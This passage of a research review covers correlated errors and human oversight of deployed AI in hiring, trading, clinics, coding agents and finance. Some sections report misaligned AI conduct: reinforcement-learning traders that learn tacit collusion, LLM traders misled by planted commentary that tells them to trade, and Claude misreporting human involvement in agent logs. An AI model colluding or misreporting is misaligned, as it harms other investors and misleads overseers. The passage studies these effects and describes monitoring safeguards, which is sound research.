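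The loss is small, and both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm if it put her first more than 75% of the time. Monoculture is therefore a drawback to weigh against accuracy, and a capable enough model can outweigh it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

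### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different developers helps firms avoid monoculture only if the developers' models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

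A comparison with human forecasters suggests that models share errors more than people do, although people might also share many because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 math questions wrong (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen questions is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look just like a shared error. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the formula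 above, because correlations between pairs of firms determine the variance but can understate how often every firm fails at once.

Dividing the number of models, n, by the bracket in that formula, 1 + (n − 1)r, gives the number of independent opinions that would carry about as much information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

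It is harder to say whether the overlap is growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a measure of agreement that was about three times as high between pairs of models from 2026 as between pairs from 2024 (0.178 against 0.056). But the 2026 group contained three frontier models and the 2024 group none, so the difference could reflect ability rather than date. Training may cause some of the overlap. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that, in controlled comparisons within one model series, training a model towards the answers people prefer raised the correlation between agents running that model by 0.24 to 0.28. This helps explain why copies of one model act alike, but it doesn't show why models from different companies do.

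Some models share fewer errors than others. On 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.90 within a group of other models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) picked groups of five models whose responses to unrelated prompts were built differently. When answering by majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. A buyer can therefore find models that complement each other, but has to test for this because the developer's name is a weak guide.

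An insurer that wants one model to check another needs to know how often both will be wrong about the same claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

A shared error was a false claim that both models in a pair accepted. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation.

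The formula also shows what happens if better models make more similar mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of claims. If the error rate halves and the correlation doubles, both are wrong on 3.1%, which is slightly better for the insurer. But the second model now catches only 38% of the first one's errors, down from 63%. An insurer that kept relying on the old catch rate would badly overestimate its protection.

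### Who gets shut out

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people may have been a poor fit for the job, so the 20% figure is not a count of wrongful rejections.

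The same simulation also supports an argument for monoculture. When each firm had one job and each applicant could take only one offer, applicants who found work got jobs higher on their own lists if all the firms used the same model. Those the model ranked highly received several offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Submitting 30 applications rather than one made a match about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

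*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor's models, which were not language models, scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. To bring that share below 0.1%, applicants would have to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere very closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

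Bommasani and colleagues also ran every applicant through every model and found that each person would have been recommended for at least one of the 1,746 positions, but people don't apply to that many. The study can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well, or how many the employers would have turned down anyway.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the original theory, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting people out of a whole field. They also think that personal agency gives reasons both for and against monoculture. Their doubt is a useful warning against treating any shared algorithm as harmful. In the pymetrics records, though, rejections clustered on the same people more than they would have if the decisions had been independent.

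### Herding among AI traders

In the best comparison with people, AI traders showed less *herding*, the economists' term for investors ignoring their own information and copying others. The usual worry in finance is that AI traders will all trade in the same direction. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the people with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. Eight traders took turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done.

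Across versions of the experiment, the models traded on their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hints and traded on the history of earlier trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and in those cases the models usually went against the crowd. They were sometimes too independent, because earlier trades can contain useful information. When the researchers told the models in which situations following others would be profitable, they did it more often but still tended to avoid it.

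In one variation, the researchers replaced the neutral colors of the original hints with red for good news and green for bad news, and the models made very few sensible trades. They weren't copying each other. Apparently, they had all learned the same association with red and green in training. Traders can therefore make the same mistake without herding in the economists' sense, so an experiment on copying can't show whether a market full of similar models is safe. Hansen and Lee say that monoculture was outside the scope of their work.

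Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied that second problem. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

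They then simulated a market in a single stock. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and language models traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely, because the models acted alike and were right about the value. In a market made up only of models, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

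In the last experiment, every model received eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the stock's stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When only models traded, the average gap rose to five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. All three always did so when the commentary was ordinary and mixed.

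This shows that shared information can make similar models dangerous where they had been helpful. It doesn't show that they are more gullible than people, because the noise traders couldn't read the commentary, and human investors might have believed it too. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, and the only thing in the simulation that contradicted it was the fair value it disputed.

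Falling prices can themselves be the shared signal. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a fall on the scale of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The drop deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when they added 400 agents whose model sold as prices fell. Automatic halts and strict loss limits, enforced by software outside the model, removed the effect. Each firm can set such limits without knowing what model its competitors use.

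The choice of model makes a large difference in these markets. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), traders running Llama 3.1 70B created severe price bubbles, while those running the newer Llama 3.3 70B kept the price almost exactly at the asset's true value. When a bubble-prone model was mixed with a steadier one, the results often fell in between, but some mixed markets were about as bad as those running only the worse model. Mixing models therefore doesn't guarantee stability, and a developer's update could change how a market behaves even if no firm changed its strategy.

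### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Collusion is a separate danger, in which traders hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied it with simulated traders that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and don't use language. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), these traders learned to earn more than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or instruction to collude.

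A made-up example shows how traders can earn more when they both buy less. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price reaches about $106.70 and each makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $105 and each makes $12,500. Other investors lose because the price reflects less of what the two traders know. But the arrangement is fragile, because either trader could make about $14,100 by buying 3,750 shares while the other bought only 2,500.

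Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which algorithms keep such an arrangement going. The first is punishment. If the price suggests that somebody has traded too aggressively, the others trade aggressively too, which makes cheating not worthwhile. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage is not too large. The second, which they call "artificial stupidity", needs no punishment. An algorithm that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may stop trying bold trades, even if they would be profitable on average. If all the algorithms learn in the same flawed way, they all become too cautious. This shared error is profitable for the traders and can persist even in efficient markets.

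The distinction matters for the law because competition authorities usually look for an agreement, and here there isn't one. It also matters for remedies, because a rule that made punishment harder would do nothing about algorithms that learn in the same way, whereas a mix of learning methods might help.

It is uncertain how quickly algorithms could learn to collude in practice. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms that set prices for goods. Their algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they had learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable. 50,000 rounds would take more than a century at one decision a day, but about six months of stock-market trading at one a minute.

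Language models could also keep prices high for reasons unrelated to collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested them in a type of auction in which human traders reliably reach the competitive price. The smallest model came closest to that price. If these models miss the competitive price even when they aren't colluding, a high price is weak evidence of collusion.

### Central banks and live markets

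Central banks take the possibility of correlated trading seriously. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, which might make markets more volatile (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that AI agents acting on their own might set off a market collapse. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (August 31, 2026), he cautioned about risks from frontier AI models and also warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction.

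A fall in AI companies' share prices, or defaults on their data center debt, would be a different problem. Either could happen even if no trader used AI, and more diverse trading models would not prevent it.

Concentration can also cause trouble without any error of judgement. If many banks depend on one supplier and its service fails, they all lose it at once. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report that proposes twelve practices for financial firms, lists concentration among the supplier risks firms should manage. A bank can arrange a backup supplier, but it can't tell whether every other bank has chosen the same one.

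According to the same report, banks are moving quickly in fraud detection, credit risk and document handling, but remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in the parts of the business that deal with customers and markets. The report also describes large trading firms and asset managers as early adopters of older forms of machine learning. Individual investors may be adopting agents faster. Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena.

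The closest real precedent is the Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Ross and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithms with similar rules reacting together. It shows that automated traders can amplify a fall, but because it happened years before anyone traded with language models, it offers little evidence of how often today's models would do so.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that had measured herding among them in live trading, although economists have had suitable measures for decades. It also found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. The lack of documented herding among AI agents is therefore only weak evidence that it does not happen.

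No experiment has tested whether AI traders become more alike when markets are under stress, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). A correlation measured on calm days could therefore be lower than the correlation under stress. To measure it properly, a supervisor would need trading records from many firms, showing which model and news sources were behind each order.

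## Field trials, usage records and surveys of deployed systems

There is little data so far on AI traders in live markets. Clinics, software developers and banks have published more about AI systems in daily use, through trials run during ordinary work, logs of agents' actions and surveys of firms. These records include the interruptions and missing information that experiments with written cases leave out, but they come from organizations that chose to publish them and may not be typical.

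### An alert system in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. In early 2024, Penda gave these clinicians a button that sent their notes to a language model for comment. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to run automatically whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up signals a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but she still makes every decision.

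*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to get the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main seven weeks of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

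These are relative reductions, and the errors were very common to begin with. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. If that was 13% of all treatment errors, the panel must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The tool had less effect on most kinds of error in its first month, before Penda began to promote it actively.

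| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. At first, both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then arranged for respected clinicians in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and it told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of these visits fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

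Workflow probably explains much of this change, since the clinicians were using the same model. But Penda's engineers also adjusted the model's instructions and cut its response time to under three seconds. Nobody randomized the coaching, so we can't separate its effect from that of faster software or more practice with the tool. The gap between 4.3% and 12.7% is also uncertain, because one that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The drop in unresolved alerts is stronger evidence that clinicians changed what they did.

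The improvement took extra time, as clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for the others. An insurer that adds a similar tool but gives its nurses no more than eight minutes per file is unlikely to see the same benefit.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyze it and selected the panel. The panel also saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, too. Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

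κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For treatment errors, kappa was 0.22. If about half of the visits contained an error, two doctors would agree by chance 50% of the time, and this kappa would mean they agreed about 61% of the time. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups rather than create one, but it makes the error rates rather uncertain.

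### Whether patients did better

A second trial began four days after the first study ended and tracked patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians across all 16 clinics and again randomly chose which clinicians had the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

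After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result leaned the other way, in the tool's favor (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the group without the tool and 90 to the group with it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit but is unlikely to have a large one.

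The two studies' results are consistent if most of the errors were harmless. The first panel found treatment errors in about half of visits, while treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty. Many primary care patients would recover within two weeks whatever the clinician prescribed. The studies used different patients and definitions, but the large gap suggests that error counts are a poor measure of harm. A deployer that halves its error count may have removed mostly trivial mistakes.

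Clinicians also often failed to act on good advice. This was a more common problem in these clinics than accepting bad advice, which is the main concern in laboratory studies of automation bias. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' choice unjustified 71.6% of the time. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why clinicians didn't follow more of its advice.

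The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare, serious harm. There were six deaths and 27 hospitalizations, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. They cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

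*Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two people read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which screening may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

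This is a good example of AI reducing human work without an apparent loss of safety. It depended on a capable model and a carefully designed process, in a field where many missed cases are eventually discovered. The same review describes a sepsis detection model that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation measured its AUC at only 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so coaching users could not have made the model's alerts very informative.

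### Skill when the AI is switched off

A person can back up AI only if she can still do the work without it. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspicious tissue on the screen during the examination. In one randomized trial of 685 patients, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The gain can be much smaller in routine work. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compares about 17,600 examinations and reports rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it, and no improvement for advanced adenomas.

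Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it in late 2021. After introducing it, the centers used it on some days but not others. In the study, 19 experienced doctors examined 1,443 patients without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of those examined in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of those examined in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

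In the later period, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI. A comparison within that period alone would show a gain of about three percentage points from AI. Yet the rate with AI was no higher than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had already grown used to it.

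The fall may have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have changed both the mix of patients and the pressure on doctors. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. This difference could be due to chance, since groups with unusually high scores often move back towards the average, with or without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

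A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
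|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. Some inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

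The results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear over time after the AI is removed. If so, the risk is greatest for an organization that uses AI most of the time and expects staff to cope without it during an outage. It could test for loss of skill by having staff handle some cases without AI throughout the year.

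Some tools may even improve people's skills. Among Penda's clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before it flagged them, although they may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. One difference from the colonoscopy software, which marks tissue as the doctor looks at it, is that AI Consult responds after the clinician has entered her own judgement.

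### How people supervise agents

Developers can see from their own logs how much freedom users give to agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which show whole work sessions in one product. It also uses a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. This sample covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation.

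New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work from the user's request until it stops. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, users switch from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible for software, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a claims nurse has no comparable way to test whether a denial was right.

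People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It does this partly because of how the model was trained, so a deployer that changes models could lose this safeguard even if its workflow stays the same.

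The records offer some evidence that deployment lags behind capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that trust and more ambitious tasks also played a part, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But time is a rough measure of autonomy because a better model may finish the same work sooner. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

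In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, about 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of actions with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

The 0.8% is the share of individual actions that were irreversible, and agents take many actions per task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 steps would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. The chance surely varies between actions, but a deployer should still ask what share of its cases includes an irreversible one. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times. These harmless edits lower the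 average, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent that pays invoices takes irreversible actions.

The data include actions in health and finance, but each sector outside software accounts for at most a few percent of the total. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The low risk score for trading is a reason to treat the ratings with caution. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, or whether a person checked an action later in the customer's own software. It also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of actions with human involvement is probably below 73%.

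The default has changed since February, when Claude Code asked new users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that, on individual and team plans, a second AI system checks actions instead and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Large business customers still have to turn this on. The February approval rates were therefore recorded under a default that many users no longer start with, and any later rise in autonomy may reflect the new default more than growing trust.

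Cursor, another coding tool, reports that its similar mode interrupts the user at least once in only about 7% of chats. Fewer interruptions may help people take the remaining ones seriously, but this figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the automatic check let through. Similarly, the 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* doesn't show how many harmful requests people approved. If 93% of the requests were sensible, approving 93% of them could be excellent supervision. Someone would have to examine a sample of the approved requests to find out.

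### What firms report about themselves

Most financial firms in the UK now use AI, but they say they give it little independence. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), in October 2026. It put adoption at 86%, as reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). That is up from 75% in the previous edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024), and 58% in 2022.

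凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest survey, reports that 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. Large institutions thus seem more cautious than the individual investors who have opened agentic trading accounts.

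"Autonomy" here is the firm's own description, which may not match how closely its staff check the agent's work. The 2024 survey asked about individual uses of AI. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of these uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. These shares count uses rather than decisions, so a tool that sorts a few complaints a week counts as much as one that screens every loan application.

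Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in 2024 nearly half of the UK financial firms using AI said they only partly understood it. In 2026, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of firms told regulators that they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances (凤凰网). The survey questions differ too much to show whether understanding has improved. But a firm that relies on a supplier's assurances probably doesn't know how often the system fails on the firm's own cases.

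About 100 firms completed the whole survey, so the 24% figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way, even if the firms were a random selection. They were also answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to sound careful. The low figure for understanding is therefore more believable than the low figure for autonomy, because it is less flattering to the firms.

Adoption surveys of the wider economy are even less informative about risk. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm can count as an adopter even if its managers only use AI to draft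 emails, which puts no customer's loan or claim at risk. To estimate exposure, researchers would need to ask how many decisions AI affects and what happens when nobody intervenes.

### Errors that nobody records

Successes are easier to notice than failures. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. If the tool had given no warning, there would have been no story to report, at least until the child became seriously ill.

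Many treatment errors can go unreported. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten weeks of the first study. If treatment errors were as common in all the visits as in the sample, about 20,000 visits had at least one. Most were probably minor, but it is unlikely that only 12 of them mattered. The tool also missed many errors. The panel found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green, and a clinic that counted only red alerts would not have looked at those visits.

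Patients' reactions can also be a misleading measure of care. Penda's patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the panel thought they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9%, compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that people judge a visit partly by whether they get the drugs they expected. An insurer that judges its system by complaints could make a similar mistake, since customers rarely complain about a payment they should not have received.

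Penda was also an unusually good place to test such a tool because it had digital records, regular audits and managers willing to spend weeks coaching staff. A clinic without these might gain less from AI, or it might gain more because its care has more room to improve. Organizations that abandon a failed pilot have little reason to publish the results, so published trials probably overstate how well a typical deployment goes.

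A deployer can estimate how many errors it misses by having two people check the same files separately. This is the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

estimated total errors = errors the first person found × errors the second person found ÷ errors both found

Suppose one nurse finds 40 errors in 1,000 claims, another finds 30, and both find 20 of the same errors. The first nurse caught 20 of the 30 errors the second nurse found, which gives an estimated catch rate of about 67% and an estimated total of 60 errors. Together they found 50 different errors, so about ten remain. The estimated total is too low if both nurses tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when they read the same AI summary, so the insurer should give the second nurse the original records.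 It should also ask the hospital for a fresh copy, in case a page was lost when the first copy arrived.

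## Documented failures in benefits, insurance, hiring, trading and banking

Courts, public inquiries and regulators can force organizations to hand over records they would not publish voluntarily. The resulting documents describe failures of automated decisions in far more detail than surveys do. An Australian royal commission and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made findings of fact, but two American lawsuits, one over care for elderly patients and one over the screening of job applicants, still consist mostly of allegations. Evidence about AI agents in customers' bank accounts so far comes mainly from press reports.

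### A debt worked out from an average

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare payments it thought people should not have received. The scheme used no AI model. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the scheme spread a person's income evenly over the financial year, compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits, and based the debt on the difference.

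Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Under a simplified formula, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each, which would entitle her to only A$50. The scheme would bill her for A$450 × 13 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate enough for someone on steady pay, but people who claim benefits have often just lost a job or work irregular hours.

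The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

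Many people could see the fault. Professor Whiteford, who later analyzed the scheme's data for the commission, warned about averaging in 2017. Tribunals struck down its use in many individual appeals, and several oversight agencies held inquiries. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. A successful appeal could clear one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. Changing the rule would have corrected every case. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people would have needed payslips more than five years old to prove a debt wrong.

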